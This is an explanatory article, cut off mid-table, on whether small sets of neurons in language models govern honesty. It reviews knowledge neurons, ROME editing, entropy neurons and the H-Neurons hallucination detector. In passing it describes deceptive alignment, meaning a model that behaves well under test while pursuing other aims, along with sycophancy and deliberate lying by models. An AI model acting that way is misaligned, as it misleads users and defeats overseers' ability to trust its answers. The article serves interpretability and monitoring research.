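# Do a few neurons control honesty? Locating behaviours in the neurons of language models

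## Neurons, honesty and what it means to locate a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, whose layers contain thousands of small numerical units called neurons. Localisation is the claim that some behaviour of a model, such as inventing an answer or giving way to a mistaken user, depends on a small, identifiable part of it. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict whether an answer will be a hallucination, meaning a fluent, confident answer that is false or unsupported. Other groups have reported small sets of neurons tied to correct answers, to agreement with a user's errors and to admitting ignorance. These findings raise the question of whether a few neurons control a model's honesty.

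Whether a few neurons control honesty matters for safety because the standard methods work on behaviour. Developers train a model on human ratings of its answers, and testers try to provoke bad ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, that these methods are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test while pursuing other aims. If a few neurons controlled honesty, a developer could watch them while the model runs. Repair might also be easy. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that further training on a specialist subject makes models worse at admitting ignorance, and that resetting selected weights recovers part of the loss. Having so few neurons control honesty would also be a weakness, because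 anyone who could edit the weights could switch it off with a very small change, and routine retraining could do so by accident.

### Inside a transformer block

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, and converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the blocks in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

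Each block has two layers. The attention layer consists of attention heads, which move information from the stream of one token to the stream of another. When a model answers a question about the author of *Hamlet*, for example, heads can carry information from the title to the position where the answer begins. The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, then processes each token separately. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, leave out normalisation and other details and write the whole block as two additions, where x is the stream of one token and X stands for the streams of all the tokens:

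x′ = x + Attention(X)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The neurons are in the MLP layer. Modern models use a gated version of it. If x now stands for whatever vector enters the layer, the layer computes

z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

and its output is W_down z. Here W_gate and W_up are matrices of learned weights that expand the stream into a longer list of numbers. The function σ is nonlinear and acts on each number separately, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry z_j is the activation of neuron j. The neuron, in other words, takes two weighted sums of the stream, passes the first through σ and multiplies the result by the second. W_down then shrinks the list back to the width of the stream.

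Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by one entry of the vector. With d_j for column j of W_down, and m neurons in the layer,

W_down z = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

Neuron j adds its activation times column j of W_down to the stream. Training fixes the column, and only the activation changes from token to token. If the column begins (0.5, −1, …) and the activation is 2, the neuron adds (1, −2, …). An activation of 0 adds nothing, and a negative activation pushes the stream the opposite way. A neuron can therefore move the stream only back and forth along one line. A large activation may matter little if the column's entries are small, which is one reason researchers compute an attribution, a score for how much a neuron contributed to an output, rather than relying on the activation alone.

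Neurons are appealing targets largely because each one contributes a separate term to this sum. A researcher can delete or enlarge that term without changing the layer's other terms. But the effects stay separate only until the next layer, because every later layer takes the altered stream as its input.

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in total. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) uses all of these neurons as the pool for its search. About 348 neurons make up 0.1% of the pool. Each of the 348,160 takes a new value at each token.

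### Three things called a neuron

Unless qualified, "neuron" means one hidden unit of an MLP layer, the z_j in the formula above. Researchers also use the word for two other things, and what a result means depends on which sense they are using.

One of these is a coordinate of the residual stream. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, average a layer's stream over the tokens of a prompt and call each entry of the averaged vector a neuron. Researchers have long used the word this way. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to any single dimension of any component's output, so that each layer of BERT, an early transformer, has 768 neurons and each of its attention heads has 64. But a coordinate of the stream is a less natural part than a hidden unit. Elhage and colleagues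 point out that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices that interact with it would change the numbers in the individual coordinates but not the model's behaviour. This doesn't work inside the MLP layer, because σ acts on each hidden unit separately. Because the stream can be rotated in this way, many researchers who study it look for a direction, a vector usually spread over many coordinates, along which some property varies.

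The other use of "neuron" is for a row of a weight matrix. Shi and colleagues rank rows by their importance for admitting ignorance and reset the ones they choose. What a row corresponds to depends on the matrix. Row j of W_up holds the weights that hidden unit j applies to the stream, whereas row k of W_down holds the weights from all the hidden units to coordinate k of the stream. A row of an attention matrix doesn't correspond to any hidden unit. Unlike activations, weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, so resetting a row is a permanent edit.

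A paper's terminology does not always show which meaning of "neuron" applies. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) refers to MLP neurons but selects them by scoring the coordinates of the vector that enters the MLP layer. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) includes units from attention layers as well as MLP layers. Figures such as "3% of neurons" in one study and "0.1% of neurons" in another therefore cannot be compared without checking what each study counted.

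### Honesty and its neighbours

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) adopts a distinction from earlier work between truthfulness and honesty. A truthful model avoids asserting falsehoods, while an honest one avoids asserting what it does not "believe", so honesty depends on the model's own information rather than on the facts. "Believe" is in quotation marks because whether a language model has beliefs in the human sense is contested.

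In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) deal with this by giving a working definition of belief. A model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, as long as its replies to related questions agree. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the capital. Shi and colleagues divide honesty into two abilities, recognising what one knows and expressing it faithfully. The user sees the same confident wrong answer whichever of these fails.

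To see all the differences, suppose a user asks several models what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The correct answer is 1932.

| Behaviour | What the model's own information supports | Circumstances | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and honest | 1932 | A plain question | "1932." |
| Honest but untruthful | 1930, by mistake | A plain question | "1930." |
| Honest about ignorance | No particular year | A plain question | "I don't know." |
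| Hallucination | No particular year | A plain question | "It opened in 1927." |
| Sycophancy | 1932 | The user insists on 1938 | "You're right, it was 1938." |
| Deliberate lie | 1932 | The model has instructions to mislead the user | "It opened in 1938." |

Researchers define these terms differently. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of hallucination as one minus the probability of a true answer. By that definition, the honest mistake in the second row is a hallucination, and "I don't know" would be one too if the scorer accepted only the year. Definitions of lying also vary. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) treats lies as a subset of untruths, while Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it. By their definition, a model that wrongly "believed" the year was 1930 and said 1932 to mislead someone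 would be lying, even though 1932 is correct.

Sycophancy is the hardest of these to classify. O'Brien and colleagues define it as unwarranted deference to the user's preferences, which doesn't specify what happens inside the model. When the user insists on 1938, the model may agree without changing its own estimate, which is dishonest, or it may change its estimate, which means only that it is too easy to persuade. Ren and colleagues keep phrases such as "new evidence suggests" out of their prompts because such phrases can change the belief they want to compare with the reply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims for the field, concedes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a system assesses as true.

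Most studies of "honesty" measure only one of these things. Often it is accuracy, which Ren and colleagues criticise because it makes a model with more knowledge look more honest. Across the 27 models they tested, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). Neuron studies also each select neurons using a narrow measure. Li and colleagues use the ability to pick the correct one of two answers, Gao and colleagues use hallucination, O'Brien and colleagues use sycophancy, and Shi and colleagues use the admission of ignorance. Neurons selected for one of these may be relevant to another, but that needs to be tested separately.

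### Five strengths of claim

A researcher who reports a set of honesty neurons may be claiming any of five things: that the neurons predict the behaviour, that removing them changes it (necessity), that activating them produces it (sufficiency), that changing them leaves the model's other abilities intact (specificity), or that no other set would do as well (uniqueness). The later claims generally require more evidence, but they do not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a set can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has a second route to the same behaviour.

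Researchers test whether activations predict a behaviour by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses recorded activations to guess, say, whether an answer is false. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Its usual score is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect separation. Plain accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model hallucinated on about 21% of the medical questions, so a classifier that called every answer correct would have been right about 79% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.5.

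A good probe would be enough for monitoring, but it is weak evidence about control. A car's brake lights predict that it will slow down, but the brakes still work if the bulbs are removed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. On the lowest rung, A correlates with B. On the middle rung, changing A changes B. On the top rung, changing A would have changed B in a particular case that has already occurred. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Activations in one layer may predict that a model will refuse a request because something in an earlier layer causes both the activations and the refusal. Sajjad and colleagues raise the more basic worry that a probe may memorise its task and reveal little about what the model represents.

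Showing that a neuron is necessary for a behaviour requires an intervention. The standard one is silencing, or ablation, in which the researcher sets the neuron's activation to zero so that its term drops out of the layer's sum. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of small subnetworks that predict the next token from the current one, gives a strict version of the test, in which removing the part must remove the behaviour. Neuron studies usually report only a change in how often the behaviour occurs. They also need a control, because damage anywhere in a network might have the same effect. Li and colleagues silence an equal number of neurons drawn at random, and Cavus and colleagues draw theirs from the same layers as the neurons under test. Matching by layer is stricter because it rules out the possibility that silencing any neurons at that depth would have the same effect.

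When silencing a neuron doesn't change a behaviour, the result is harder to interpret than when it does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey of a technique for splitting activations into interpretable features, notes that redundant pathways can make a part look dispensable even though the model uses it. Silencing the neuron together with its backups would solve this, but nobody knows in advance which neurons are the backups. Gemma 3 4B has about 60 billion possible pairs of neurons, and many more groups of three. Researchers therefore rely on shortcuts that may miss the combination that matters.

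Researchers test sufficiency by scaling or patching activations. Scaling multiplies a neuron's activation by a chosen factor while the model runs. A factor of 0 silences the neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged, and anything above 1 amplifies it. Gao and colleagues used factors from 0 to 3, and warn that strong amplification may push the model into internal states that it never reaches in ordinary use. Patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. Campbell and colleagues, for example, recorded attention-head activations while a model was instructed to be honest, then inserted them into a run in which it was instructed to lie. Both methods leave the rest of the network in place, so "sufficient" here means sufficient with the help of the rest of the network. A stricter standard, which *Bigram Subnetworks* calls faithfulness, requires the selected part to replicate the behaviour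 as it occurs in the full model.

Even a successful patch may mislead us about how the model normally works. The survey of sparse autoencoders describes a case, found by Makelov and colleagues, in which a patch changed the model's answer by sending a signal along a route that had been inactive before the intervention. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims of this kind, lists the absence of such routes among the assumptions of patching. Using an inactive route may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the model, but it matters a good deal for the claim that honesty resides in the patched neurons.

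An intervention is specific if it changes the target behaviour and little else. If a neuron serves several purposes, silencing it to reduce false answers may also impair the model's grammar or arithmetic. A model may also give fewer false answers simply because it has stopped answering questions. Researchers check for such side effects by testing the altered model on unrelated tasks. Poor specificity can also make the main measurement unreliable. Li and colleagues found that when they set their selection threshold too low, they selected so many neurons that silencing them impaired the model's ability to follow instructions, and they could no longer evaluate its truthfulness properly. Resetting or silencing a few neurons is an attractive repair only if it leaves the model's other abilities intact.

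Most readers will take a phrase like "the honesty neurons" to mean that the set is unique, which random controls cannot establish. A chosen set may easily outperform random neurons while many other sets do equally well, because neurons whose activations rise and fall together carry nearly the same information. For this reason, Cavus and colleagues separate detection claims from localisation claims. The common selection method is a probe with an L1 penalty, which penalises the size of the weights and drives most of them to exactly zero. Among closely correlated neurons, it tends to keep one arbitrarily and discard the others. Researchers can check for this by repeating the selection on a resampled version of the data and comparing the two sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of ten with five in common have a Jaccard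 similarity of 5/15, or 0.33. A low value means that the method picks different neurons each time, even if each set predicts well.

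## Earlier searches for neurons that hold facts or set confidence

Researchers looked for neurons that hold facts before they looked for neurons tied to honesty. In 2020 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP layer works like a memory made of keys and values. A neuron's key is the set of weights leading into it, which determine which inputs activate it, and its value is its column of W_down. On this view, a model's ability to name Ireland's capital might depend on a few neurons that activate when a user asks for it and that make "Dublin" more probable.

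### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for such neurons in a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT fills in blanks, so the prompts took the form "The capital of Ireland is ___". The researchers gave each neuron an attribution score. Let a be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let P(t) be the probability of the correct answer when the researcher fixes that activation at t. The score is

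Attr = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by raising the activation from 0 to a in 20 steps, averaging the slopes and multiplying by a. For a neuron changed on its own, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), which is the probability the correct answer would lose if someone silenced the neuron. The slope at a would be quicker to compute, but it can mislead. If a neuron's effect has levelled off, the slope there is close to zero even when silencing the neuron would matter a great deal.

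A neuron's high score on one prompt may reflect the prompt's wording rather than the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore used an average of about nine wordings for each fact. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron, then kept only those that most of the wordings had in common. They adjusted the cutoff for "most" until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five, so their figure of about four neurons per fact partly reflects the range they chose.

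As a baseline, they selected neurons by activation alone. The table compares the two methods across 27,738 facts.

| | Selected by attribution | Selected by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts about the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts about different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability after silencing | −29.03% | −1.47% |
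| Change in the correct answer's probability after doubling the activations | +31.17% | −1.27% |

These changes are relative, so an answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 if silencing had its average effect, and might well remain the model's first choice. Some fall was also expected, because the attribution score already measures the effect of silencing a neuron. A more independent test used text from the web. The selected neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both halves of a fact (with the answer masked), compared with 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the first half.

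Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from the W_down columns of about four neurons and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. They presented this as a proof of concept. Their attribution method stayed in use longer, and Li and colleagues' method for selecting truth neurons derives from it.

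### Grammar neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". One BERT neuron stood out for the plural words "these" and "those", and another for "this" and "that". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less probable, including words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", and made most singular words more probable. By the standards of the earlier study, BERT stores grammatical number in these two neurons.

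That alone does not refute the idea that neurons store facts, since a memory could hold grammar as well. The small size of the effect is a bigger problem. In one test set, BERT gave the grammatical word the higher probability in every pair before silencing and in 94.8% of pairs afterwards. This was the largest drop in any of the four sets for which Niu and colleagues compare choices before and after. Silencing the neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed which word was more probable. Silencing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less probable. That word usually occurs with a plural noun but does not require one, since English allows "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to appear together as well as the rule of grammar.

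Later studies cast doubt on the idea that each fact has its own fixed neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that for many facts the relevant neurons change with the wording of the question, and that attention layers matter too. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applies the same attribution method to 20 prompts at one layer of a model with 3,072 neurons per layer. Eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Silencing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas it should have fallen if those neurons stored the fact. The paper suggests that these neurons route information already supplied by attention heads, and that the method mistakenly treats a neuron's influence on the answer as evidence that it stores the fact. Twenty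 prompts and one layer are a small basis for a general conclusion, but the results show how a neuron can get a high attribution score without storing a fact.

The broader view that MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge still has support. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the studies of knowledge neurons and fact editing strong evidence for it. This view is about whole layers, so it can be true even if no fact has four neurons of its own.

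### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) looks for facts in layers rather than single neurons. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of patching that takes three runs. In an example from a later study, the researcher first records the model's activations as it completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. In the second run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. In the third, the researcher keeps the noise but restores the recorded output of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token. The resulting rise in probability is the tracing effect for those layers at that token. The largest average effects appeared in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

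The same paper introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which replaces one fact by changing W_down in a single layer. It adds a matrix built from two vectors, u and v, so that the layer's output for activations z becomes

W_down z + (v · z) u

ROME chooses v so that v · z is large when the subject produces the activations z, and chooses u to favour the new answer. For most other subjects v · z is small, so the edit has little effect on them. Edits at the middle layers carried over best to new wordings and disturbed other facts least. The paper presents this as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the facts were.

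In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, should work best on facts with a large tracing effect there. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

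The earlier study had averaged over facts before comparing tracing with editing, which hid large differences between facts. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects at layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet ROME could rewrite them at layer 6. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with three other editing methods, and with other tasks such as erasing a fact. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation in editing success.

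Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. An edit could therefore work at a layer even if the information did not originate there. They conclude that causal tracing does show where a model carries information about a fact, but that this is a different question from where to intervene.

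Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed that the mismatch may arise because a rank-one edit, like a misleading patch, works through a route that was inactive before the intervention.

Niu and colleagues tested what such an edit changes by using ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still described Ottawa as Canada's capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". In another test, they edited the model to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". In GPT-2 XL and a Llama 2 model, ROME succeeded on over 96% of the prompts it targeted but did much worse on synonyms and reversed facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns", or regularities in the use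 of words, rather than knowledge. The Ottawa result is weaker evidence for this than the toothache result, because a model might learn the two directions of a fact separately even without an edit. The toothache result is harder to explain if the edit changed what the model knows about teeth.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) partly defend localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and argue that this is because it focuses on the output. It tends to pick out the parts that turn a recalled fact into an answer, so editing those parts may leave the fact itself in place. They trained probes on each layer to find the layers where an athlete's sport first became readable. They then retrained only the MLP layers in that range to make three models associate some athletes with the wrong sport.

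To see whether the old facts were gone, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The new answers also held up better in multiple-choice questions after the lookup-layer edits. The advantage was small on some tasks, such as changing the sport of every basketball player at once rather than of selected athletes. Still, the experiment suggests that localisation can help with editing if it follows the steps of a computation rather than only the final answer. However, the researchers located ranges of layers, which are far larger than any set of honesty neurons.

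### Neurons that set confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how a small group of neurons regulates a model's confidence. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 whose columns of W_down had unusually large entries but seemed to favour no particular words. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons were probably doing something useful. One group named them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

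The explanation depends on a step that the block formulas in the previous section left out. Before a model converts the final stream x into scores, it normalises it. Leaving aside some learned constants, GPT-2 computes

scores = W_U (x − m) / s

where m is the mean of the entries of x, s is their standard deviation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small the stream has 768 dimensions, and W_U shrinks about a dozen directions almost to nothing. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Whatever they add to x therefore makes almost no direct contribution to any score. But it does increase s, and s divides all the scores.

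Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 4 and 2. Their probabilities depend on the difference between the scores, and are 0.88 and 0.12. If an entropy neuron doubles s, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, so the model is less confident but its first choice is the same.

Direct logit attribution, a common way to find out what a neuron does, multiplies the neuron's column by W_U to show which tokens it favours. For an entropy neuron the result is close to zero for every token, because the calculation ignores the change in s. To capture this change, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the effect on the model's predictions twice, once letting s change and once holding it fixed. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons the effect was much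 smaller with s fixed, and in some cases most of it disappeared. Normalisation accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

Stolfo and colleagues also studied one neuron in GPT-2 Small when a passage repeats and the model becomes very confident about what comes next. Preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average during the repeat cut the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and greatly reduced it on confident mistakes, as hedging would. Disabling certain attention heads that detect repetition made the neuron less active, so it was responding to a signal from elsewhere in the model. Stolfo and colleagues found that another group, token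 frequency neurons, regulates confidence differently. These neurons directly change the scores the model gives to tokens, which moves its predictions towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text.

Later work supports the mechanism but finds that it does not explain all differences in confidence between models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) shows that disabling the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium changes entropy far more than prediction error, but that the loss of these neurons does not fully explain why models without normalisation are overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Their confidence differs, but their entropy neurons are largely the same, so these neurons cannot explain the difference. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025)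 finds that disabling entropy neurons affects whether a model answers from its prompt or from its stored knowledge more than disabling random neurons does, so their effects may extend beyond confidence.

Confidence about the next token also differs from honesty about ignorance. A model may have high confidence in a fact but low confidence in the next token, because the fact can be phrased in several ways. If the model always outputs the token with the highest score, dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot turn a false answer into "I don't know".

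### Successful edits and the location of honesty

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used truthfulness to test whether a successful edit shows where a model controls a behaviour. They began with an existing method that uses probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. The method then shifts each selected head's output in the direction from false answers towards true ones. This made the model more truthful, and it worked far better on the selected heads than on random ones. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that truthfulness depends on those heads.

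The comparison was somewhat unfair because the same activations had determined both the choice of heads and the vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit they could for each set of heads. Sixteen random heads then did about as well as the selected ones, and both sets came close to the result of training the attention layers throughout the model. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each matched the full result, though none of the five had been good at predicting truthfulness.

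These were attention heads, and a trained edit can introduce behaviour that the original model did not have, so the experiment does not settle whether truthfulness has a location in the model. It does show that making a model more truthful by editing one place is very weak evidence that truthfulness is located there, unless comparable edits elsewhere fail. This applies especially to repairs that retrain selected weights. Silencing a neuron adds no new information to the model, so a loss of honesty after silencing is better evidence that the neuron was involved, but the neuron may only pass on or adjust something the model computed elsewhere.

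## Neurons whose activity predicts false answers

In the study that introduced H-Neurons, Gao and colleagues recorded the activity of every MLP neuron while a model answered trivia questions, and looked for the neurons that best predicted a false answer. They then scaled those neurons to see how the model's behaviour changed, and checked whether the same neurons already predicted false answers before the model was trained as an assistant. They tested six open models, two each from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families.

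### Collecting true and false answers

The questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, letting the model choose at random among likely tokens, and kept only the questions it got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Replies of "I don't know" did not count as wrong. The training set had 1,000 cases of each kind.

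This filter removes errors due only to chance in the sampling, but it doesn't distinguish between a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times and one that makes ten different guesses. A model that always dates the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1930 may be making an honest mistake, while one that says 1927, then 1935, then 1941 is inventing its answers. The filter counts both as hallucinations, so H-Neurons predict false answers, only some of which are failures of honesty.

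The filter also makes false answers correlate with hard questions, so a neuron that responds to obscure subjects would predict hallucination in this training set just as well as a neuron that helps invent answers. Questions that the model gets right only some of the time could help distinguish the two kinds of neuron, but the filter removes them. Some of these questions appear in the tests, for which the researchers sampled only one answer per question.

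In a reply such as "The bridge opened in 1927", only the year is false. Gao and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark the tokens that carried the factual claim. In the notes to their published code, they report that a detector trained on these tokens is more accurate than one trained on the whole reply.

### Measuring a neuron's contribution

Neuron j's output is the vector z_j d_j, its activation times its column of W_down. Gao and colleagues divided the length of this vector by the length of the whole layer's output:

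CETT_j = ‖z_j d_j‖ / ‖W_down z‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a neuron's column has length 0.3 and its activation is 2, so its output vector has length 0.6. If the layer's output has length 12, the neuron's score is 0.6/12 = 0.05.

The name CETT, short for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", comes from research on making models faster. In *ReLU² Wins*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) wanted to know how many weak neurons a model could skip. They added up the output vectors of all the neurons below a threshold and divided the length of the sum by the length of the layer's output to get the CETT. In Llama 2 7B, skipping about 70% of the neurons gave a CETT of only 0.2 and lowered average benchmark performance by about 1%. The H-Neurons study uses the same ratio for one neuron at a time, so its measure is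 not cumulative.

Gao and colleagues describe the ratio as the fraction of the information flow that comes from one neuron. This is loose because the ratios in a layer need not add up to 1. Two neurons can each have a high score even if their outputs are equal and opposite and so cancel out. The score also ignores the sign of the activation. In the example above, an activation of −2 would also give 0.05, although it would push the stream the other way. Unlike the attribution score for knowledge neurons, the score does not measure how the neuron's output affects the answer. CETT can still be useful in a detector, but a high score is not evidence that a neuron caused a false answer.

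For each of the 2,000 replies, the researchers averaged every neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens. This produced two lists per reply, 4,000 in total, each with one entry per neuron.

### How the L1 penalty selects neurons

A logistic regression then learned to recognise the 1,000 lists that came from the answer tokens of false replies. The other 3,000 lists served as counterexamples. They came from the answer tokens of correct replies and from the remaining tokens of all replies. The aim was to exclude neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact, or whenever it writes a sentence. (A formula in the paper labels the correct answers as the target, but this seems to be a slip, since the paper's text and the notes to the code both make false answers the target.)

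Write x_j for neuron j's average score and θ_j for its weight in the regression. The estimated probability that a list comes from a false answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 + …))

Let y be 1 for a list from a false answer and 0 for any other. Training looks for the weights that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ |θ_j|

The first sum runs over the training lists and grows as the predictions get worse. The second sum, the L1 penalty, runs over the neurons, and λ sets its strength.

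Some restriction of this kind is necessary because, with hundreds of thousands of neurons available to explain 4,000 examples, a regression without a penalty could fit the training data perfectly in countless ways, mostly by memorising it. The L1 penalty adds the same amount, λ, to the loss for every unit a weight moves away from zero, including the first. If λ is 1 and moving a neuron's weight away from zero would reduce the prediction error by only 0.4 per unit, the move would increase the total loss, so the weight stays at exactly zero. If the move would reduce the error by 3 per unit, the weight grows until increasing it further would reduce the error by only 1 per unit. The penalty also tends to keep only one of several closely correlated neurons, because the first removes most of the error that the others could have removed.

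The common alternative, an L2 penalty, depends on the square of each weight. It barely penalizes very small weights, so almost every neuron receives one. Gao and colleagues report that an L2 detector is typically 1–3% more accurate, and they recommend it to anyone who only wants to detect hallucinations. A few neurons are enough to predict false answers fairly well, but the sparse detector uses so few because of its penalty, and a detector that uses many more does slightly better.

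H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights, so a larger contribution from one makes the detector more likely to report a hallucination. How many there are depends on λ. Gao and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that gave the highest sum of the detector's accuracy on answers not used in training and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons silenced. Including TriviaQA performance helps avoid choosing neurons that the model needs for other purposes.

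The size of the H-Neuron set depends partly on what happens when the neurons are silenced. This is sensible for someone who hopes to repair the model, but it means the search favoured sets that could be silenced while the model still answered trivia well. If a model passes that test, it is not independent evidence that its H-Neurons are specific to false answers.

### Detection in six models

Gao and colleagues tested the detector on equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right half the time. They trained it only on TriviaQA but also tested it on NQ-Open, another set of questions based on Wikipedia, and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They wrote further questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name, where any confident answer is a hallucination. For comparison, they trained detectors on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

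The table gives the accuracy of the H-Neuron detector in per cent, followed by that of the random one.

| Model | H-Neurons (approximate number) | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 160 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 13 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
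| Gemma 3 27B | 240 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
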